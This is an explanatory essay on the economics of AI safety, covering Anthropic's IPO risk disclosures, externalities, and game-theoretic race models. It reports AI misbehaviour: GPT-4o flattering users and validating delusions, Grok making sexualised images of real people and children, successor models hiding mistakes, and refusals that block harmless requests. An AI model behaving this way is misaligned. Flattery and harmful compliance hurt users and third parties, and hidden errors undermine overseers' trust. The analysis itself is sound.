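# Is unsafe AI more profitable than safe AI, and does the prospect of human extinction restrain shareholders?

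## What are the two claims, and who makes them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend money, computing power and time on making their systems safer. They also give up some usefulness, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. Researchers often call this burden the alignment tax. Some people claim that a developer can earn more, at least for a while, with unsafe AI, meaning systems built or released with less testing, fewer safeguards or less delay than their known risks call for. Others reply with the shareholder argument, which is that owners would never let this end in catastrophe because human extinction would make their shares worthless.

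### Anthropic's prospectus

Both camps can cite the registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to offer its shares to the public in 2026. A company must file this document, the Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, before it can offer shares to the public in the United States. Its main part is a prospectus, which describes the business and lists the "risk factors" that could cost a buyer money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, told prospective buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The phrase had also appeared in a draft that reporters saw in late September, which The Straits Times covered in *Anthropic warns AI may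 pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

The risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and run to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, devoted 38 pages of its filing, out of more than 250, to risk factors.

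The length of Anthropic's list of risks proves little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. They have a legal motive, because investors will find it harder to sue a company for hiding a danger it disclosed. Much of Anthropic's list covers troubles any large technology company might face, such as lawsuits, hackers, new regulation and the loss of key staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi went through the filing closely and complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. On that reading, Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warning did not keep buyers away. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale of 1.127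 billion shares closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made a commercial case for safety. He told Fortune in late 2025 that the company's business success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because enterprises want models they can control and understand; Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relayed the remark. If he is right, a developer seldom has to choose between safety and profit. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because Anthropic was preparing a share sale and advertises its caution. The company seems to have been less confident when it wrote for investors. According to a machine-written summary at the head of the report in The Straits Times, it admitted in the September draft that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

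### The claim that unsafe AI pays

As a set of premises, the argument against Amodei's view runs like this:

1. Making an AI system safer costs its developer money, computing power, time or usefulness.
2. Rivals may not pay that cost, and a developer that pays it alone can lose customers and investors to them.
3. Much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people outside the company, or comes only after the company has taken its profit.
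4. So a developer can earn more from unsafe AI than from safe AI, at least in the short run.

In Anthropic's case, the clearest burden of safety work is the time it takes. The company uses its own models to help build their successors, and thezvi understood the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can fully automate that work. CBS News reported that Anthropic also conceded in the filing that new models could follow one another too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Competition pushes the company to shorten the time it spends on testing. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could advance faster than safety.

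A developer could slow down regardless of what the others do, but Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By thezvi's account, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but regards the rest of the plan as useless unless the whole industry joins in. The second premise thus applies even to a company whose managers take the danger seriously.

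The third premise rests on what economists call an externality, which here means harm that a decision does to people other than those who make it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost an AI developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of damage. The company would bear only $4 million of that damage, through lost customers and legal claims, and strangers would bear the other $46 million. Testing would then leave the company $6 million worse off, although everyone taken together would gain $40 million. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will skip it. Delay has a similar effect, because if the damage comes five years after the release, some of the shareholders who enjoyed the early profits will have sold their shares by then.

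Even when a court finds a company responsible for harm, part of the cost can fall outside the company, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at the offering can lose at most $83, whatever the company's models do. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, the owners could lose their entire stake and the victims would still bear most of the cost.

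Anthropic doubts that insurance could fill such a gap. In a passage that CBS News quoted, the company wrote that a single insurer, and perhaps even all insurers together, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The shareholder argument

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. If humanity dies out, every share that a human being owns becomes worthless.
2. The owners and managers of frontier developers know this.
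3. They want to keep their wealth and their lives, and they can steer the company.
4. So they will prevent an AI catastrophe.

A share normally entitles its holder to dividends (a portion of any profits the directors decide to pay out), a vote on certain questions, and a portion of whatever is left if the company closes and has paid its debts. The holder can also sell it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* explained that buyers of Anthropic's shares get one vote apiece, though the founders can outvote them, and that the company does not plan to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. Nearly all the value of such a share therefore lies in future years. The shareholder argument relies on this, because someone who owns a claim on distant profits ought to care whether humanity survives long enough for the company to earn them.

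In an ordinary bankruptcy, bondholders, who have lent the company money, are paid first, and shareholders get what remains, which is often nothing. But thezvi remarked, while comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, that the two would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone.

The usual way to measure how strong this motive is is to calculate expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let V be the value of a share if all goes well and p the probability that extinction wipes it out. The expected value of the share is then (1 − p) × V, so the risk lowers it by p × V. An owner who cared only about money would pay up to that amount to remove the risk, and up to half as much to halve it. If V is $83 and p is 1 percent, that amount is 83 cents a share. At the same probability, it is $15 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, which would fund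 a good deal of testing. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out what the owners would pay to stay alive.

The second and third premises have some support in the case of managers. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each hold 1.3 percent of the company, a stake worth about $19.8 billion at the offering price, according to Forbes estimates reported by Financial Express. They also know about the risk. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that people within the organisation have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk, according to IBTimes UK. One of its safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, has put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to The Straits Times. The premises are more doubtful for public shareholders. A Reuters analysis, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic’s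 IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, discussed how odd it is that the company needs "mortal investors" to pay for a technology that, by its own account, might end humanity.

People do argue this way, though in online debates about AI risk they tend to speak of chief executives rather than shareholders. One defender of the AI companies compared the head of a developer to a king who orders an untested vaccine for all his subjects and takes it himself, so that he dies too if the chemists have made a mistake. The defender thought this shared risk was a better safeguard than asking executives to debate their critics, because an executive can lose a debate without changing course but can't escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. The critic in that exchange replied that people who build such systems stand to make good money and face no fines or criminal penalties for the risk they impose,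 so companies should be expected to go ahead with or without a sound plan.

A broader version of the argument says that people are less inclined to make or use any technology the more it endangers them. Its defenders grant that this can fail when a technology benefits each user greatly, poses little danger to the user but a lot to outsiders, and becomes safer only slowly. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting those conditions, because a state may accept a high risk of accidents in exchange for deterring an invasion. On this reasoning, AI that works like a weapon is a more plausible route to disaster than AI that companies sell as an everyday product.

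### Survivable disasters and extinction

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of harm as if they were the same. Customers can see some failures and take their business elsewhere. For example, a model might invent figures in a report, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might delete a client's files. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question about model misbehaviour is whether it stops the AI companies from growing.

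A survivable disaster is far worse, but courts, markets and most people still exist after it. If AI agents disabled a whole country's hospitals for a month, the developer might go bankrupt. Victims would sue it, legislators would respond, and an investor with money spread over many industries would take a loss and keep investing. Rivals would probably suffer too. According to Mint, Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the entire industry's reputation.

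After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to collect damages. The shareholder argument, taken strictly, applies only to extinction, whereas the claim that unsafe AI is more profitable gets most of its support from harms that people survive. Both could be true of the same company. It might cut corners where strangers would bear the harm, while its managers still avoided anything they thought likely to kill them. The claims conflict only if the shortcuts that raise profits also raise the probability of extinction.

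Anthropic's wording does not make clear which of these dangers the company meant. "Catastrophic" can describe a survivable disaster, and researchers on the subject also use "existential" for outcomes in which people live on but permanently lose control of their future. In another passage, Anthropic wrote of risks "to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". The Los Angeles Times columnist who quoted Anthropic took this as a warning of extinction, which is narrower than what the company wrote.

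### Questions that the premises raise

If safety costs money, in which markets, if any, do customers pay enough extra for a safer system to cover the cost? If rivals won't pay for safety, would a company really copy them when doing so could ruin it? The premise about harm to outsiders raises two more questions: can courts and insurers make the company pay for enough of the damage, and has the threat of ruin made companies in other dangerous industries careful? The premise about the short run raises the question of what AI developers have done so far when safety was expensive or slowed them down.

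On the shareholders' side, what does an investor lose in an extinction that they would not lose by dying in some other way? Must a company stop making money when its human owners are gone? If owners know about the danger, does that knowledge affect the prices they pay for shares? Could they make a developer respond to the danger, and would they want to? How large would the risk have to look before an owner with every reason to fear extinction chose caution over the profit on offer?

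## When does safer AI earn more, and when does it earn less?

A developer recovers the cost of safety only if customers choose the safer product or if courts or regulators make the unsafe one expensive to sell. Whether that happens depends largely on who suffers when a system fails and how soon they find out.

### Who notices the harm

Developers have the strongest commercial reason to prevent failures that immediately harm the paying customer. If a bank's AI agent deletes a ledger, the bank discovers the loss that day, knows which product caused it and can cancel the contract. A developer keeps the customer by preventing such accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them even without regulation or moral concern.

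Even so, customers can reward safety only if they can observe it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A buyer who compared the scores would have seen no reason to pay extra for accuracy.

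The financial reward for safety is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. If a man pays for an image generator and uses it to make a nude picture of a colleague, he gets what he paid for, and she can't respond by cancelling a subscription. She may be able to sue, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, it can be hard to trace such harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built the application or the user. They treat this as a typical market failure.

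Developers earn the least from removing dangers that appear only in later, more capable systems. A model that hides its mistakes does little damage while it drafts emails, but a successor that also hid them could do a great deal if it ran a power grid. Customers aren't losing money to that danger today, so they won't pay much to remove it. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, observed that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, but that no one could hold them liable if it caused human extinction.

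The safety research that companies publish fits this pattern fairly well. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Training models with human feedback, which also improves the product, made up 39 percent. They found no papers on containing a system that might be working against its developer, and none on the dangers that arise when AI systems interact with one another. They expected companies to have little incentive to study those interactions later. The count is two years old and leaves out unpublished work, and researchers choose their subjects for many reasons besides money, so it is suggestive at best.

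### The case that safety sells

The best example of safer AI earning more is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots popular. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes models respond more helpfully. A model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and useless. For this part of safety the alignment tax is negative, so a developer that skipped the work to save money would have a worse product to sell.

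Safer AI can also earn more from business buyers. An insurer that lets a chatbot advise its policyholders will get the blame when the chatbot makes something up, so it has good reason to pay more for a model that does so less often. Amodei had buyers like this in mind when he credited Anthropic's commercial success to safety.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator who now runs a fund that backs AI safety companies, makes a wider version of this argument in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He points out that people made about five billion airline journeys in a year because decades of work had made flying safe enough to take for granted. He also cites cybersecurity, an industry he values at $300 billion, which lets companies do business online with some confidence. His fund has invested in companies that write insurance standards for AI agents, protect small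 businesses from hackers and check where a customer's AI computations take place. His forecasts call for some caution because he will make money if they are right, but he has also backed them with his investors' money.

The airline comparison suits Ralston's argument because airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, so they want safety. When a product endangers strangers rather than its customers, somebody has to create the demand for safety. Some people who want a safety industry argue that companies will buy its products once lawsuits, fines and bad publicity have made accidents expensive. That is plausible, but the business would then depend on law rather than on customers' preferences. Others worry that a safety company will drift towards whatever its customers currently want. Ralston concedes that existential threats from AI systems with the wrong goals "are unlikely to yield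 to purely profit-driven solutions".

### What safety costs

Safer AI can earn less when testing delays its release. A developer that expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month gives up about that much by testing it for another month. If the product had a long life, the developer might collect the money later. But a better model may replace a frontier model within a few months, so most of the delayed revenue is never recovered. Customers may also sign with a competitor during the delay. Bengio and colleagues list this loss of market share to less cautious rivals among the reasons companies may do too little to reduce risk.

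Refusals cost money too, even when the filter is accurate. Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for each dangerous one. The mistaken refusals annoy customers, who don't see the attacks that the filter prevented.

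The remaining large cost is computing power. A second model that checks every conversation for problems uses chips that could have served paying customers or trained the next system. A developer can use fewer chips by checking only a sample of conversations, but it will then miss more problems.

People who think that recklessness is profitable also point to companies that cut corners and prospered. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both remain giants of their industries. These cases show that a company can survive being caught, but not that it profited from cutting corners. A fair test would count the companies that cut corners and failed, and estimate what Volkswagen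 and Boeing would have earned by behaving better.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on what safety researchers should work on, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the developers involved knew how to do better, or could have found out, and did not think it worth the money or trouble.

### One provider and its competing clients

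These pressures pull in different directions, and a formal model helps to show which one wins and when. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several client firms that compete with each other. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

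1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

At each step everybody maximises profit, and the provider foresees how the agencies will respond.

For an agency that uses the chatbot, each booking costs a + b/n^β, not counting the provider's fee, where n is the amount of safety data behind that agency's version of the chatbot. The first term, a, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training can't prevent. The second term is the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, and β sets how quickly it falls as n grows. If a is $10, b is $2 and β is ½, a booking costs $12 with one example of safety data and $10.20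 with a hundred. Another three hundred examples save only ten cents more.

Because the savings shrink, each agency stops where one more example would cost as much as it saves. In Tsoy's model that point is

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per booking rises. An agency tops up the provider's data until it reaches this n. If the provider has already gone that far, the agency adds nothing.

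The agencies make their chatbots safer than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot lets an agency take bookings from its rivals. Much of that agency's gain is therefore a loss to the others. With four agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas make each agency's profit twice as sensitive to its own costs as the whole industry's profit is. If β is 1, each agency ends up with about 41 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

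When Tsoy also counts what buyers gain from cheaper and more plentiful services, the same four agencies invest too little. More competition does not always help, because each additional rival reduces the agencies' profits, so each agency has less business to protect and spends less on protecting it.

In the basic version of the model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents, so it gains from safety only by charging higher fees. It must also pay for training before bargaining begins. If $1.5 million of extra safety training would be worth $200,000 to each of ten agencies, the total gain would be $2 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of that gain, it collects $1 million and loses $500,000 overall, so it won't do the training. The agencies would gladly share the cost, but each negotiates alone and none can commit the others.

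The shortfall can be large. If the provider charges a flat subscription, gets half the gains from each bargain, and has general data that carries over only moderately well to the agencies' work (an exponent of ½ in the model), it will collect a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. The agencies make up the difference themselves, so the finished chatbots may be just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies leave all the safety training to the provider, it may do too little or too much, because rivalry makes them willing to pay more for safety than is in their joint interest.

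Tsoy finds that moving part of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider does not increase safety spending, because the provider passes the cost back through its fees. Adding new liability on top of what the agencies already bear does increase it, as long as training can prevent most of the accidents in question. If training can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and everyone has less to gain from safety.

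A minimum safety rule for the finished chatbots has no effect if the agencies already meet it. A higher minimum makes them collect more data, and the provider collects at least as much as before. A rule for the provider alone never lowers the total amount of data collected either. If the agencies are also collecting data, a moderate minimum for the provider raises the industry's joint profit, because the provider was collecting too little, but the provider earns less. A very strict rule could lead agencies to give up the chatbot or drive the provider out of the market.

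Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers small, frequent accidents that become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates, and it assumes that training on this data never makes an AI less useful, so it leaves out mistaken refusals. Harm to outsiders influences the agencies only if it leads to a fine or damages their reputation. The model therefore supports the claim that safety is profitable where customers notice failures, though even there the provider may leave much of the work to its clients. It doesn't support the same claim about dangers that customers can't see or that haven't yet appeared.

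### When a weak rule makes things worse

Tsoy found that a minimum rule never reduces safety, which conflicts with an earlier result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). That paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling that safety quadruples the cost.

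In the simplest example, a developer and a specialist reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The product already exceeded this minimum, but the developer can now contribute nothing, because the law makes the specialist provide all the required safety. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's drops to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

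Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. They also show that rules for both firms can help everybody. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each firm's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the firms would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking it. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

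Tsoy attributes the backfiring to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and the market. In Tsoy's model, competition already drives the client firms to a certain level of safety, so a rule below that level gives the provider no new work to push onto them. Both papers argue from formulas and invented numbers, and neither model has been fitted to data from AI companies. A regulator who didn't know which model was closer to the truth would still have reason to set a minimum for the developer as well as its clients, because neither model gives a case where that does worse than a weak rule for the clients alone.

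### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

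Before the release, several of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said can favour agreeable answers. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints after the release that the chatbot was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

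The commercial pressure continued. The New York Times revisited the affair that November in an article republished as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to the passages in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, and managers had overruled them. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The Decoder connected this to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which only very fast revenue growth could justify.

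OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and that some were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold.

Customers pushed OpenAI in both directions. The trial shows that users can prefer a riskier product when they first try it, but within days enough of them complained to make the company reverse course. People who disliked the flattery could complain, but someone whose delusion the chatbot was confirming might have been quite content. This evidence doesn't show how either version affected OpenAI's income. Turley's message is the closest thing to evidence that safety lost the company business, but the newer model differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its caution, and he also blamed the strongest competition OpenAI had ever faced.

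### Grok's sexualised images

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly involved people who weren't its customers. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it complied. The New York Times put Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

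xAI first answered reporters with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". After California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January, the company announced technical restrictions. It also limited image generation to paying subscribers, and critics accused it of charging for the abuse instead of stopping it.

Investors showed little sign of alarm. On January 6, 2026, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. It had also won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, around the time Grok was calling itself Adolf Hitler, according to a headline reproduced in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*.

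The scandal may still have cost xAI money. Investors had probably agreed most of the terms before it broke, and they were investing in the company's future, in which image generation may play only a small part. Without figures for subscriptions and cancellations, nobody outside the company can say whether the images attracted more customers than they drove away. The order of events suggests that the threat of legal action did more than lost sales to change xAI's behaviour, roughly as one would expect when the victims are strangers. But bad publicity came at the same time and may also have had some effect.

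### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which could deter other government contractors from using its models.

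Anthropic still refused. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. But many people responded by downloading Claude, which rose to first among free iPhone apps in the United States that weekend.

Of the three cases, the lost contract is the clearest example of a safeguard losing a developer a sale, because the buyer said what it objected to and then left. OpenAI's agreement also shows how quickly a competitor can take the developer's place. Anthropic still sold shares to the public later that year.

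The success of that sale does not show that the refusal earned Anthropic more money, because nobody knows how the company would have fared had it given in. The rise in downloads suggests that some people approved, but the dispute had also given Claude wide publicity, and a free download brings in no money by itself. Businesses that bought Claude that year may have done so because it wrote good software.

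## Why might a company choose the unsafe path even if failure would ruin it?

The threat of ruin makes a company careful only if being careful would save it, and in a race it may not. A company that expects rivals to replace it if it plays safe can lose its market that way, as well as fail by taking a dangerous gamble. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

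Game theory studies choices like this, where the result for each party depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose two shops on the same street both open on Sundays but sell no more in total than they would in six days. Both owners would prefer that both shops close on Sundays, but whichever closed alone would lose customers to the other, so both stay open.

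### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, here 30 percent. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

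A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that cared only about money might have an e close to 1, because its shares could be worth very little once a rival had built the decisive system. Owners who also wanted to stay alive would have a lower e, since they would survive a rival's success. The shareholder argument relies on e being low.

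Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

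safety = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take more care when capability matters more than corner-cutting (a large µ), and less care when there are more of them or they dislike losing to each other more.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
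|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, because they can then tell when they need to take risks to win. A team that knows it is weak will cut its safety, since it would probably lose otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety when the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know any capabilities, including their own, can't adjust their safety in either way.

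More teams usually mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that an industry split among more companies devotes more of its resources to speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability relative to safety (µ) at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

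The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real company. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though some safety work, such as training with human feedback, improves the product. But it shows that rational teams can accept a large chance of disaster without misjudging it or wanting it. Governments may reason the same way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials in a future race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival.

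### Speed, inspections and the final prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divided the race into rounds. In each round two companies share a market worth b. A safe company pays a cost c, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves s times as fast, which also gives it a larger share of the market. A company therefore earns the following in each round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
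|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, a safe company earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, so being unsafe is more profitable in both cases.

Han and colleagues then added a chance that someone discovers the unsafe work. If that happens, the company earns nothing that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. When the chance is one half, a company facing an unsafe rival earns 1.8 by playing safe and 1.5 by cutting corners, so safety is now more profitable. Against a safe rival, however, cutting corners still earns 1.2 instead of 1. With these numbers, safety earns more whatever the rival does only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 58 percent.

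Even frequent inspections may achieve little if a large prize is close. The first company to finish the race wins the prize, and a company caught cutting corners loses that round's income but keeps its lead. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a market worth 4. Speed then matters far more than inspections. When the prize is very distant, companies depend on their income from each round, and inspections matter more than speed.

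An unsafe company also runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. When the prize is close and unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two unsafe companies do worse than two safe ones if p is above 33 percent. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better to cut corners as long as p is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, companies that copy their most successful rivals end up unsafe, although they would all earn more if all were safe. With five companies in each race, the upper figure rises to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

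Han and colleagues warn that safety rules can do harm if the risk is low, because the rules slow useful innovation. But they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race. This leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to regulate the companies.

### Ruined by caution

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used the same round-by-round earnings of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. Their race lasts nine rounds on average, and the winner gets a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie. Suppose each company decides at the start to be safe or unsafe throughout, and that an unsafe company which wins or ties loses everything with probability p. On average, the companies then earn:

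- 59 each if both are safe, which is nine rounds at 1 plus half the prize;
- (1 − p) × 121.6 for an unsafe company that faces a safe one, from nine rounds at 2.4 plus the whole prize;
- 5.4 for the safe company in that race, from nine rounds at 0.6 and no prize;
- (1 − p) × 68 each if both are unsafe, from nine rounds at 2 plus half the prize.

If an unsafe company has a 60 percent chance of losing everything (p = 0.6), two safe companies get 59 each, while two unsafe ones can expect 27.2 each. But an unsafe company that switched to safety while its rival stayed unsafe would get only 5.4, so it accepts the risk. Even with a 90 percent chance of losing everything, it would expect 6.8 by staying unsafe, which is still more than 5.4.

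Mutual safety is an equilibrium if p is at least about 0.515, because a company can then expect no more from betraying a safe rival than the 59 it gets when both are safe. Mutual recklessness is an equilibrium if p is at most about 0.921. Between those values, the companies could settle into either, and a company's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. At a p of 0.6, safety is the better choice only if the company is at least about 68 percent sure that its rival will be safe.

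The risk discussed so far is private, meaning it ruins only the company that takes it. Extinction is a shared risk because it would also ruin the company's rivals and everyone else.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Fernández Domingos and Han didn't study shared risk, so the calculations in this part extend their figures and are not results from their paper. Suppose one unsafe company exposes both companies to the whole risk p, and a second unsafe company adds no further risk. A company facing an unsafe rival then expects (1 − p) × 5.4 if it plays safe, because its caution no longer protects it, and (1 − p) × 68 if it plays unsafe. Playing unsafe is therefore the better reply at every p below 1. Even when disaster is 99 percent likely, the company expects 0.68 from playing unsafe and 0.054 from playing safe.

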